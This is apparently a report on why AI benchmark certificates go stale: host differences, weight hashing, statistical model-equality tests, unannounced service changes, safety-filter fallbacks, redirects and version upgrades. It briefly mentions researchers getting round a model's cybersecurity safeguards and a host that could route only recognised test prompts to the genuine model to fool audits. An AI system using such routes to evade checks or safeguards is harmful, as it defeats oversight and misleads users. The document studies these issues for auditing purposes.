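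A similar gap appeared on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI claimed more than 25% for o3 in December 2024, while Epoch AI measured about 10% in April 2025, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. The model had changed here too, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says the gap may also have come from OpenAI using a stronger harness, more compute or a different selection of problems (180 instead of 290).

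The choice of problems probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If the 290 problems include nearly all of the 180, OpenAI's run solved at least 45 and Epoch AI's only about 29. Adding problems can lower the percentage solved but not the number solved, so in that case most of the difference has to come from the model, the harness and the compute. Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's run, so it could not separate their effects.

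Even the 10% score should be reported with the version of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12 more, together 42% of the set (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026), so a new model's score on the revised problems isn't directly comparable with o3's score on the old ones.

### The same weights on different hosts

When a developer publishes a model's weights, many companies can host it. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, with four runs for each and everything else held constant, and found that every model's scores differed between hosts. GLM-4.6 varied most, from about 80% to below 40% across 15 hosts, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

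Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and then counted it as a wrong answer, so a halved score does not mean that the host halved the model's ability. Several hosts rejected requests because of rate limits, while others returned empty or cut-off answers. A host that delivers only half of its answers will score 40% even if 80% of the delivered answers are right. An undelivered answer is as useless to a router as a wrong one, but the router can send a failed request to another host, whereas it may never discover that an answer is wrong. A certificate should therefore count undelivered answers separately.

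Other faults change the model's answers. When Epoch AI sent requests to Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, the reasoning setting for gpt-oss got lost, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. Some hosts also cut answers off at a lower token limit than they advertised. Scores can also depend on the interface used to send requests to the model. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of agents, between its own interface and the standard one.

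Bedrock also trailed in a separate comparison of gpt-oss-120b, cited in ndurner's blog post *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*. It scored 6.3 points below the best host on GPQA Diamond and 4.9 points below the best on IFBench, a test of following instructions. A different host came first on each benchmark. Later measurements showed higher accuracy. In ndurner's own security tests of the smaller gpt-oss-20b, two combinations of chip and software sometimes differed by 10 points or more. Both the chip and the software changed, so the tests can't show which caused the difference.

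Willison observes that knowing a host's numerical precision isn't enough to predict how well a model will do there. Willison considers tool use especially fragile, because models learn an exact format for calling tools and a host may not reproduce it correctly. If M's harness let it run programs, a host that garbled those calls could ruin M's repairs without affecting its knowledge of Python.

Hosts don't always differ, however. Epoch AI found larger problems with the recent GLM-4.6 than with established models such as Qwen3, which fits a common pattern of early bugs that hosts fix over time. When it needed a secure host for DeepSeek-V3.2, it first ran public benchmarks on Fireworks and on the developer's own service, and it reports that the model did equally well on both. Requests to Fireworks still failed at a very high rate, so Epoch AI tested a random sample of 100 problems and retried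 each one until the request went through.

A certificate for an open model should therefore name the host used in testing, and a relying party that uses a different host should run some of the same tasks there before trusting the score.

### Checking the files

Whoever holds the weights can identify them with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. With SHA-256, a common method that produces a 256-bit hash, changing a single weight gives a completely different result, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. If M's laboratory tested weights on its own machines and printed their hash on the certificate, a customer with a downloaded copy could confirm in minutes that the files match.

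A matching hash confirms only the files that were hashed. Chat templates arrange a conversation into the format the model expects, and Epoch AI lists outdated ones among the reasons that hosts differ. An issuer should therefore also hash the template, the configuration and the files that define how text is split into tokens. Even then, the hash does not cover hardware or serving software.

A hash mismatch shows that the file changed, but not whether the model behaves differently. Saving the same weights in another file format changes the hash but not the model's behavior. Rounding the weights to four bits also changes the hash, and may lower the model's score by several points. A mismatch therefore calls for a new test but doesn't by itself disprove the old score.

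Tools raise a similar difficulty. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* proposes hashing the source code of open tools, but for closed tools only the public description (name, version and interface) can be hashed. If the owner of a closed tool changes its code but not its description, the hash stays the same.

When the provider keeps the weights private, customers can't hash them. The provider can publish a hash, but customers then have to trust that its servers load that file. Some secure hardware can sign a statement of what it is running, which reduces the trust required if the provider uses it. Otherwise, outsiders have only the model's answers as evidence of which model is running.

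### Checking the answers

The simplest check is to compare scores. Suppose M's weights are public and a customer suspects that a host's copy repairs 70% of bugs instead of 78%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the customer would need to test the host's copy on about 470 bugs and a trusted copy on another 470, if the two sets are independent. That is more bugs than the laboratory used to certify M.

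Comparing the text of the answers can be cheaper, because two models that repair equally many bugs may still write noticeably different code. Model equality testing treats this as a two-sample problem. The tester sends the same prompts to a trusted copy and to the host, collects several answers from each and asks whether both sets could have come from one source. A suitable statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

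MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are different answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ are different answers from the host, and k measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are, such as the share of positions where their characters match. If both sources run the same model, answers from different sources should be about as similar as answers from the same source, so the result should be close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.40 within the trusted copy, 0.42 within the host and 0.38 between the two, the result is 0.40 + 0.42 − 2 × 0.38, or 0.06.

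To check whether 0.06 could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the labels "trusted copy" and "host" among the answers to each prompt and recalculates the statistic, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 0.06 or more, the tester concludes that the two sources differ.

The number of answers needed to detect a substitute model depends on how much it differs from the trusted copy. Suppose that, for a certain kind of prompt, the trusted copy starts its reply with an explanation 60% of the time and the substitute does so 40% of the time. A simple comparison of those rates needs about 95 answers from each source for an 80% chance of detection, or roughly four answers per source to each of 25 such prompts. If the rates were 60% and 55%, it would need about 1,500 from each.

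A detected difference may be harmless. A host that adds a system prompt or uses a different temperature will fail the test even if it runs the right weights and repairs just as many bugs. The customer therefore has to match those settings first, which isn't always possible. Epoch AI points out that methods for detecting quantization and deployment bugs need a correctly installed local copy, knowledge of the host's software and access to settings such as the random seed, which not every host offers.

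Passing the test doesn't prove identity either. The hosted model may differ from the genuine one by too little to detect with the sample used, or only on other kinds of prompt. A dishonest host could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Testers can make this harder by mixing their prompts with ordinary requests.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* proposes a check that suits a host that substitutes another model only some of the time. A verifier picks past requests, runs them again on the declared model with the recorded inputs and settings, and flags any answer that differs by more than an agreed tolerance. If a share ε of all answers would fail this check, the chance that n randomly chosen answers all pass is (1 − ε)ⁿ. After n passes, the verifier can therefore conclude with confidence 1 − α that

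ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

With α at 0.05, 59 passes limit the share of failing answers to about 5%, and 299 passes limit it to 1%. This bound covers only answers that the check would flag, and the tolerance determines which answers those are. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* found a 5.8-fold spread in how consistently a model repeats itself, across nine models from seven providers. A less consistent model needs a wider tolerance, which may let a close substitute pass, such as a copy of the model with rounded weights.

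Both methods also need a copy of the declared model that the tester can trust. For a closed model, only the provider has one. A customer who repeats old requests through the provider's interface can detect that the service has changed since the earlier answers, but can't establish that it was ever the system on the certificate, because both sets of answers could come from the same substitute.

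## Changes in the service behind an unchanged model name

A provider can change what customers receive while keeping a model's name and weights fixed. Anthropic says three parts of its service may change behind a fixed name: the router that assigns requests to servers, the safety classifiers, and the sampling logic that picks each token from the probabilities the model calculates. It tells customers that an update to this infrastructure is the most likely cause if a previously stable model starts to behave differently. Since August 2025, bugs in the router and the sampling logic and deliberate changes to the classifiers have altered what some Claude customers received.

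M's score of 78% could therefore go out of date even though the hash of its weights is the same as on 1 March. To measure how much results change, someone has to put the same questions to the same model name on two dates.

### One model name, a year apart

Facchini did this as part of the experiment with mock investments, in which a model read a start-up's pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how many euros. The 216 profiles covered every combination of two genders, six origins and six universities, half of them elite, with three names for each gender and origin. Each model judged every profile 25 times per pitch, making 5,400 calls per model for each pitch. Facchini ran the experiment on 14 September 2025 and 14 September 2026, then again on 18 and 19 October 2026 with five more pitches, for a total of 248,400 calls.

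Only one model, OpenAI's snapshot `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14`, was still available under its old name after a year. The prompt files from the two Septembers are identical byte for byte, so any change in the answers cannot come from the prompts.

Facchini expressed each preference as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average investments divided by the standard deviation of the investments. The largest preference, for founders from elite universities, fell from d = 0.47 to 0.37, or from about €17,000 to €13,000 per founder. In 2025 the model also invested more in founders with French names than in those with white American names (d = 0.30), but in 2026 it no longer did. The penalty for having attended a Chinese university shrank by 60%, and the penalty for a British university shrank by 79%.

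A joint test of all nine effects gave p = 0.005, so an unchanged model would produce a shift this large in the overall pattern only about once in 200 tries. But no single effect passed the strictest test. The 5,400 answers involve only 36 founders' names, and a model tends to treat the same name similarly each time. The conclusion should also hold for other names, so Facchini calculated a second set of p-values from the differences between names.

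Running nine tests also makes a false positive more likely. The Holm correction compensates by multiplying the smallest p-value by nine, the next by eight and so on. It raised the p-value for the change in the French premium from 0.015 to 0.131, and the p-value for the change in the elite premium, the third smallest, from 0.084 to 0.585. If the conclusion is limited to these 36 names, the fall in the elite premium is significant, at p = 0.029 after correction. There is good evidence that the pattern changed, but only weak evidence about which part of it changed.

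The October round indicates how much the same model varies over five weeks. GPT-4.1's elite premium was 0.38 in October, almost the same as in September. For four of the nine effects, the change over the year was at least four times the change over five weeks. For three others, including the preference for women, the two changes were similar. These ratios are rough. The elite premium's ratio is about ten only because its five-week change happened to be 0.01, and sampling error alone would often produce a change of several hundredths.

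Two other models, DeepSeek-V4 and Mistral Large, showed no detectable change between September and October either. GPT-5.6 Sol's elite premium halved, from 0.34 to 0.17, but the change was not consistent across names. The premium had moved almost as much within a single September run, from 0.27 in the first half to 0.42 in the second, so Facchini attributes the drop to an unstable model rather than a changed service.

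Claude Fable 5.1's elite premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88, and this change did pass the strict test (p = 0.009 after correction). Both runs used the same settings, and the server returned the same model name with every answer. In October the first fifth of the calls took 48 minutes and the other four fifths took 18 minutes, and the answers to identical prompts varied more than in September. A move to different servers partway through the October run could explain both the change in speed and the extra variation. But Facchini reran each model only once, and so can't tell whether Claude's change was real or noise.

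Facchini also cannot say what happened to GPT-4.1. OpenAI acknowledges that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output, but it gives no dates. The 2025 records don't include the model name returned by the server, and OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far. The results are as consistent with an unannounced replacement of the weights as with a change in the service.

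The experiment measured bias rather than skill. A model's preference among founders and its ability to repair Python bugs could each change without the other. Testing one snapshot twice, a year apart, also can't show how often snapshots change. The result means a relying party can't assume that a dated name guarantees the same behaviour, but it doesn't show how much to subtract from M's 78%.

### Faulty servers

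Providers sometimes explain what went wrong. In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three bugs, none involving the model's weights, that had made some of Claude's answers worse over the previous weeks.

The first bug began on 5 August, when the router started sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a change in how Anthropic balanced the load between servers sent many more to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16% (InfoQ, 2025).

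The other two bugs began on 25 and 26 August. A misconfiguration of the company's TPUs, AI chips designed by Google, caused errors when the models generated tokens. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The last bug was in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip. It disrupted the step that shortlists the most probable next tokens and affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

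An ordinary benchmark score could easily have missed the routing bug. If a share q of requests reaches faulty servers, where the model succeeds at a rate s′ instead of its normal rate s, its expected score is

(1 − q) × s + q × s′

Suppose M had the same routing bug. If q were 0.8%, M would score 77.4% instead of 78% even if every misrouted repair failed. If q were 16% and 60% of misrouted repairs succeeded, M would score 75.1%, which is still inside the interval on its certificate. At that q, the score would drop below the interval only if fewer than about 53% of misrouted repairs succeeded.

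Nevertheless, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A small share of misrouted requests can affect this many users because each programmer makes many requests. If each request independently has a 0.8% risk of being misrouted, there is a 30% chance that it happens at least once in 45 requests.

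In practice the requests weren't independent. Once a request had reached a wrong server, its follow-ups tended to go there too, so some users had the problem for a whole conversation while most never had it. This sticky routing makes a fault harder to find by testing. Suppose a tester had split M's 400 bugs evenly across five long sessions during the worst hour, and every session had stayed on the server where it started. The tester would have had a 42% chance of missing the faulty servers, and each session that did reach one would have affected 80 repairs.

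The share of misrouted requests also depended on where customers bought access. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Considering this bug alone, a certificate based on a test through Vertex AI would have stayed accurate for other Vertex AI customers but been wrong for some hours for people who bought the same model directly from Anthropic. Hosts can therefore differ even when the developer keeps the weights private and controls how others serve them.

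Anthropic took weeks to diagnose the problem because the bugs overlapped. InfoQ quotes the company as saying that each bug "produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates", so users' complaints did not suggest a single cause. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September but did not finish rolling out the fix on Bedrock until 18 September, more than six weeks after the bug first appeared.

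### Defaults, memory and a line in the prompt

In spring 2026 Claude Code users again complained of worse results. This time the causes were further from the weights, in the product built around the models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. Customers who called the models directly through the API were unaffected. A score for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code therefore went out of date on 4 March, but one that a laboratory had measured through the API with its own harness would have remained valid.

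On that day Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results at medium effort but much shorter waits, and it announced the change in a dialog box. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, but most of them kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. Anthropic restored high effort as the default on 7 April. In this case the tests had detected the loss, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind it.

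The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made an edit. To save money when someone resumed an old session, Anthropic meant to delete this reasoning once, after an hour of inactivity, but the program kept deleting it at every later turn. The model continued with almost no record of its own reasons, and users saw it repeat itself and choose odd tools.

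The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and Anthropic's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which test suites rarely include. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to find, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause, and it fixed the bug on 10 April. M's laboratory would probably have missed the bug as well. If the laboratory gives M 400 bugs to repair in quick succession, no session is idle for an hour, so it would still measure 78% while programmers who returned to a session after a longer break got worse repairs.

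On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and usually no more than 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss. After further complaints, Anthropic removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

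A drop of 3% is smaller than the margin of error on M's certificate, about four points either way. A search through many evaluations will also turn up a few such drops by chance, and Anthropic gives no margin of error for this drop. Chance is a less likely explanation, though, because both models lost the same amount. Anthropic didn't publish the share of traffic that any of the three changes affected, so outsiders can't work out the average loss.

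Retesting at intervals can miss such changes. A tester using Opus 4.6 in Claude Code would have had medium effort on 15 March, medium effort and the memory bug on 1 April, and only the memory bug on 8 April. On 12 April everything was back to normal, and on 18 April the new prompt line was in force. The model's name and weights were the same on all five days. A single retest on 12 April would have found nothing wrong, and the certificate would have been out of date again four days later.

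Changing the default reasoning effort can also change one measurement without affecting a related one. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten models on 20 moral dilemmas using two methods. In one, the models rated each course of action on a numerical scale, and Huang used the ratings to calculate a stance between −1 and +1. In the other, they answered pairs of opposed questions, such as whether they approved of the action and whether they opposed it. A consistent model that answers yes to one should answer no to the other.

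Claude Opus 5's stance shifted by only 0.06 between no reasoning and maximum reasoning, but its answers to the paired questions changed more. Without reasoning, those answers depended partly on the word "yes" or "no" and on the order and labels of the options. At maximum reasoning, all of these effects were small. If a provider changed the default from one setting to the other, a certificate based on the ratings would still hold, but one based on yes-or-no answers might not. Huang therefore treats the model version, request settings and date of serving as part of the system being measured.

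Defaults can also differ between a company's products on the same day. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the model runs at high effort by default in Claude Code and at medium effort in Claude Cowork and on the Claude website.

### Filters that pass requests to another model

Safety filters can have a larger effect than any of these changes, because a filter may send a request to a different model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 together with Claude Mythos 5, which it offered only to selected partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the two have the same weights. In Fable 5, classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. When they flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the user sees a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback and expected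 it in fewer than 5% of sessions.

The same weights can produce three levels of performance on the same task, depending on whether the classifiers flag a request and what happens to flagged requests. Anthropic found that Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 when the classifiers don't flag requests, and about as well as Opus 4.8 when they do. In one set of cyberattack tests, Anthropic ran Fable 5 in a mode that blocked flagged requests instead of passing them on, and the model made no progress.

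At launch, another safeguard applied to requests for help building frontier language models, such as designing the systems that train them. Fortune (2026) reports that Fable 5 still answered these requests, but that Anthropic deliberately made it less effective and did not tell the user. The original system card, quoted at length in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, lists the possible methods. Anthropic could alter the prompt, use "steering vectors" to push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction, or use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights and leaves the rest unchanged. The last method is hard to classify as either a service change or a replacement, because a flagged customer would get the published model with some extra training.

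Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. A tester who drew 400 requests at random from all traffic would have had an 11% chance of including even one affected request. But Anthropic also expected the affected requests to come mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average number of requests, the weakened system would have answered roughly 30% or more of their requests. AI developers probably send more than the average, which would lower that share, but a change that is negligible across all customers can still be serious for a few. A certificate of skill at building training software would have been false for the customers most likely to want one.

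The secrecy lasted two days. After widespread criticism, Anthropic announced on 11 June that it would make the safeguard visible and that flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 like the others. "We made the wrong tradeoff", a spokesperson told Fortune. The change did not restore Fable 5's full ability on these tasks, but it let a router see that another model had answered and leave that answer out of Fable 5's record.

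On 12 June the US government put export controls on both models after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, it had a new classifier that blocked this method in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Facchini records the return as a documented service change with unchanged weights.

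The new classifier matters for certificates like M's because Anthropic acknowledges that it flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though it doesn't say how many more. The formula for faulty servers also applies here, with q as the share of flagged requests and s′ as the older model's success rate on them. If a new filter flagged 15% of the bug reports sent to M, and an older model repaired 40% of those, the expected score would fall from 78% to 72.3%. If the filter blocked those requests instead, the score would be 66.3%.

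These figures assume that the filter flags easy and hard bugs at the same rate, and that every customer has the same share of flagged work. A cybersecurity filter would probably flag security software much more often than a program for drawing charts. A team with 60% of its bug reports flagged should expect about 55%, while a team with none flagged would still get 78%. An issuer that knows what subject the filter covers can report tasks on that subject as a separate stratum, so that a change in the filter affects only one line of the certificate.

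Filters can also become less strict. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained classifier that had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. By then, flagged biology requests went to Claude Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. A biology score from June would therefore have understated how well the Fable 5 service performed in August, because Fable 5 answered many more of the questions itself and a newer model answered most of the rest.

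Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, have the same weights but different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. That gap of about five points is larger than Fable 5.1's lead over Opus 5, which scored 52.3%. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with its normal safeguards on and let Opus 4.8 finish the cybersecurity tasks that they interrupted. It says such interruptions probably lower Fable 5.1's scores.

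Chance may account for part of the gap. Anthropic gives no margin of error for Terminal-Bench 4.0, but on a related science test the standard error was 3.5 to 4.5 points per model. If it was similar here, the difference between two models would have a standard error of five points or more. To isolate the safeguards' effect, a tester would need to know which tasks the safeguards interrupted and compare the two models on those tasks alone.

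Anthropic's rule for scoring tasks interrupted by safeguards also varied between tests. It gave Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 a zero for these tasks on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and did the same for Fable 5 on AutomationBench, which covers business workflows. On other tests, it counted the fallback model's result. Scoring a zero shows what a customer gets with fallback switched off, while counting the fallback result shows what a customer gets if they accept answers from an older model.

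Two customers can also get different service under the same model name because they signed up at different times. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from keeping the record of the model's reasoning after editing earlier parts of a conversation, as a defence against copying. Accounts opened before the release could still do this. If a laboratory with an old account used a harness that depended on such edits, a new customer couldn't reproduce the laboratory's score, even on the day of the test.

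### Redirects and notice periods

A provider can also keep a model name but connect it to a different model. On 8 October 2026, Google began answering requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` with Gemini 3.8 Flash. This is a replacement rather than a service change, but a router can't tell the two apart. Google recorded the redirect in its changelog, but routers don't read changelogs. Because requests keep working, a redirect is also less likely to be investigated than a shutdown, which makes them fail.

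Facchini tested Gemini 3.7 Flash in September and found an elite premium of 0.41. In October, Facchini requested 3.8 Flash by name and found a premium of 0.61. Anyone still relying on an audit of 3.7 Flash after 8 October would have been using the wrong figure for a model they had not chosen.

Providers promise notice before they retire a model. Facchini compared the policies of five providers and one host with what happened to the models in the experiment, using pages from 29 October 2026.

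| Provider or host | Stated minimum notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 for specialised variants; about 2 weeks for previews | GPT-4.1 snapshot: 3 months' notice of its shutdown on 14 January 2027 |
| Mistral | 6 months; 1 month for models not in general release | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months' notice before 31 May 2026 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Fable models unavailable from 12 June to 1 July 2026; Fable 5.1 to stay until at least 1 September 2027 |
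| Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek | 2 to 3 weeks; 3 days for redirects | DeepSeek-V3.1 withdrawn from its standard service on 14 May 2026 |
| Google | None for stable models; 2 weeks for previews | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 3.5 months' notice before 1 June 2026; Gemini 3.7 Flash redirected on 8 October 2026 |

The longest notice period promised is six months, while New York City accepts a bias audit for a year. In the two cases where Facchini could compare promised notice with actual notice, OpenAI and Mistral each gave about half of what they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason in this case. Two cases are too few to show how providers usually behave. Facchini classified the 43 passages behind this comparison with help from a language model, and no second reader has confirmed the classifications.

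Customers could do little if a provider broke its promise. The notice periods appear in documentation, which a provider can rewrite at any time. In the public contracts that Facchini read, every provider reserves the right to change or discontinue the service, and none guarantees that a particular model will stay the same. Large customers may have privately negotiated better terms.

These notice periods also apply only to shutdowns and, at Together AI, to redirects. No provider in the comparison promises to warn customers before it changes a filter, a default or the software on its servers. M's holder could therefore give six months' notice of M's retirement, keep to it, and still change the service behind the certificate every week until then.

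## New model versions: how much of the old score carries over

Suppose M's holder replaces it with a successor in September, and the laboratory tests the successor on the same 400 bugs with the same harness. The successor repairs 314 bugs (78.5%), against M's 312 (78%). The total barely changes, but the successor repairs more single-file bugs than M did (232 against 216) and fewer multi-file bugs (82 against 96).

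A customer whose work is 80% multi-file could expect M to repair 66% of its bugs and the successor to repair about 60% (0.2 × 96.7% + 0.8 × 51.3%). Only customers with less than about 43% multi-file work gain from the new version. The laboratory's own mix is 40% multi-file, close to that break-even point, so its overall score hardly changes.

### Gained and lost tasks

A lost task is one that the earlier system solved and the later one fails. A gained task is the reverse. Tasks that both systems solve, or both fail, don't affect the difference between the scores, so

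new score − old score = (gained − lost) / number of tasks

The laboratory kept the result for each bug, so it can count both:

| Stratum | M repaired | Gained | Lost | Successor repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-file | 216 of 240 | 18 | 2 | 232 of 240 |
| Multi-file | 96 of 160 | 4 | 18 | 82 of 160 |
| Both | 312 of 400 | 22 | 20 | 314 of 400 |

The new version made two more repairs overall, but the outcome changed on 42 bugs, with 22 gains and 20 losses. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses only those 42. If the two versions were equally good, each change would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. Multi-file bugs had 18 losses and 4 gains, and a split at least that uneven would then occur about 0.4% of the time. Single-file bugs had 18 gains and 2 losses, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.04% of the time. The test therefore flags both the fall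 in multi-file repairs and the rise in single-file repairs. Applied only to the total, it would flag neither, because a split at least as uneven as 22 to 20 would occur 88% of the time.

Using the same bugs twice makes the test more sensitive. If the laboratory had given the successor 160 new multi-file bugs and it had repaired 82, an ordinary comparison of 60% with 51% would give p = 0.11, too high to flag the fall. The laboratory also chose its strata before the test, which matters because searching many subgroups afterwards would turn up some falls by chance.

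### Early measurements, and the dispute over GPT-4

Customers of machine-learning services had this problem before chatbots. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Did the Model Change?*, sent each of 12 fixed datasets to three commercial services in spring 2020 and again a year later. The services judged the sentiment of a text, recognised emotions in faces or transcribed speech. Accuracy changed by more than one percentage point in 12 of the 36 pairs of dataset and service.

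Most of these changes were between one and three points, but the score of Google's speech service changed by more than 20 on one set of spoken digits. IBM's fell by 7 on another, partly because it transcribed "four" as "five" more often. Amazon's sentiment service improved on three datasets and got worse on the fourth, so a customer could not have inferred an update's effect on one kind of text from its effect on another.

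Three of the same researchers then turned to chatbots. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The revised version of their study gives these results for GPT-4:

| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy numbers", a puzzle with digits | 83.6% | 35.2% |
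| Code that passes its tests exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same code with non-code text removed | 52% | 70% |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Questions answered through a search agent | 1.2% | 37.8% |

GPT-3.5 often moved the other way. Its accuracy on prime numbers rose from 49.6% to 76.2%, while its score with the search agent fell by almost nine points.

On the medical questions, 12.2% of GPT-4's answers changed, although its accuracy fell by only 4.2 points. Some of the changes may have replaced one wrong answer with another. With the June version, between 4.2% and 8.2% of the answers must therefore have gone from right to wrong, and at most 4% from wrong to right.

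The first version of the study used only prime numbers in the first task, and it led to headlines about whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They distinguish between a model's capabilities, which come from its long and expensive initial training, and its behaviour, which developers regularly adjust by fine-tuning. A model can keep a capability but stop showing it in response to a particular prompt.

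Narayanan and Kapoor gave the models 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "composite". On a test containing only primes, this change in the usual answer looks like a collapse in ability. They also pointed out that the study had checked whether GPT-4's code ran without edits, not whether it was correct.

The revised study supports Narayanan and Kapoor on code. The June version had added formatting marks around its programs, and once Chen and colleagues removed the marks, more programs passed than in March. The evidence on prime numbers is more mixed. Half the numbers in the revised test were composite, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 50%, whereas GPT-4 scored 84% in March. The disagreement may arise because Narayanan and Kapoor excluded composites with factors below 30, while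 Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites, including even numbers. The March version may have recognised the easy composites and guessed at the rest.

The June version had also stopped writing out its reasoning. Its average answer on this task shrank from 638 characters to 4, even though the prompt asked it to think step by step. The capability may have survived this change in behaviour, but nobody showed that a different prompt would have restored the March score.

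Even if the reply is right on every task, it doesn't help someone who depended on the old behaviour. A company that passed GPT-4's code straight to another program would have seen 90% of it fail in June, up from 48%. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, noting that users work hard to find prompts that suit their application, and that code built on a model can break when the model's behaviour changes.

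A certificate covers the whole tested system, including the harness, so the correct June score is 10% under the original harness and 70% under one that strips the extra text. A customer using the original harness would call the new version much worse, while a customer using the other would call it better. James Zou, one of the researchers, told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

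### Prompts fitted to the old version

A new model sometimes does worse than its predecessor because it is given prompts written for the old one. Anthropic warned in *Claude Opus 4.7* (April 2026) that the new model takes instructions more literally than earlier ones, so old prompts can produce unexpected results, and advised customers to re-tune their prompts and harnesses. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the company Tursio took a couple of months to move its prompts to a new model the first time, and that a structured method with a set of migration tests cut this to a couple of weeks.

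The prompt can determine whether an upgrade helps or hurts. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive models grade how relevant a passage was to a search query, and compared the grades with human ones. On one dataset, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini lowered exact agreement from 55.8% to 35.6% when the prompt asked for the grade directly, but raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% when the prompt made the model work through a list of questions.

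An issuer can therefore give two scores for a successor. Customers can use the score under the old harness to see how the successor will perform if they change only the model name, and the score under a re-tuned harness to see how it could perform after some work on their own harness.

### Trust scores across open-model release lines

In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) audited how scores for truthfulness, fairness and safety, rather than skill, carry over between generations of a model. They tested three successive generations of each of four open release lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). They gave each of the 12 models 200 fixed items from each of five benchmarks, using three different prompts, and averaged the scores over the prompts. That gave 40 comparisons between successive generations.

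The score changed by 8.00 points on average, ignoring direction. Some of that could be noise, so Fan and colleagues estimated how much the scores would change if the true rates had stayed the same. They pooled the results of all three generations, used the pooled rate as the true rate for each, and simulated the scores 5,000 times. The simulated changes averaged 2.22 points, so the observed drift was 3.6 times as large. The simulation treats every answer as independent, although the same items recur throughout, so the ratio describes the size of the drift and isn't a formal significance test.

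Later generations did not reliably score higher either. The score fell in 19 of the 40 comparisons (47.5%). Qwen's score on BBQ, a test of social bias, rose from 40.7% to 65.0% and then fell to 43.0%. Carrying the second generation's score forward would have overstated the third's by 22 points.

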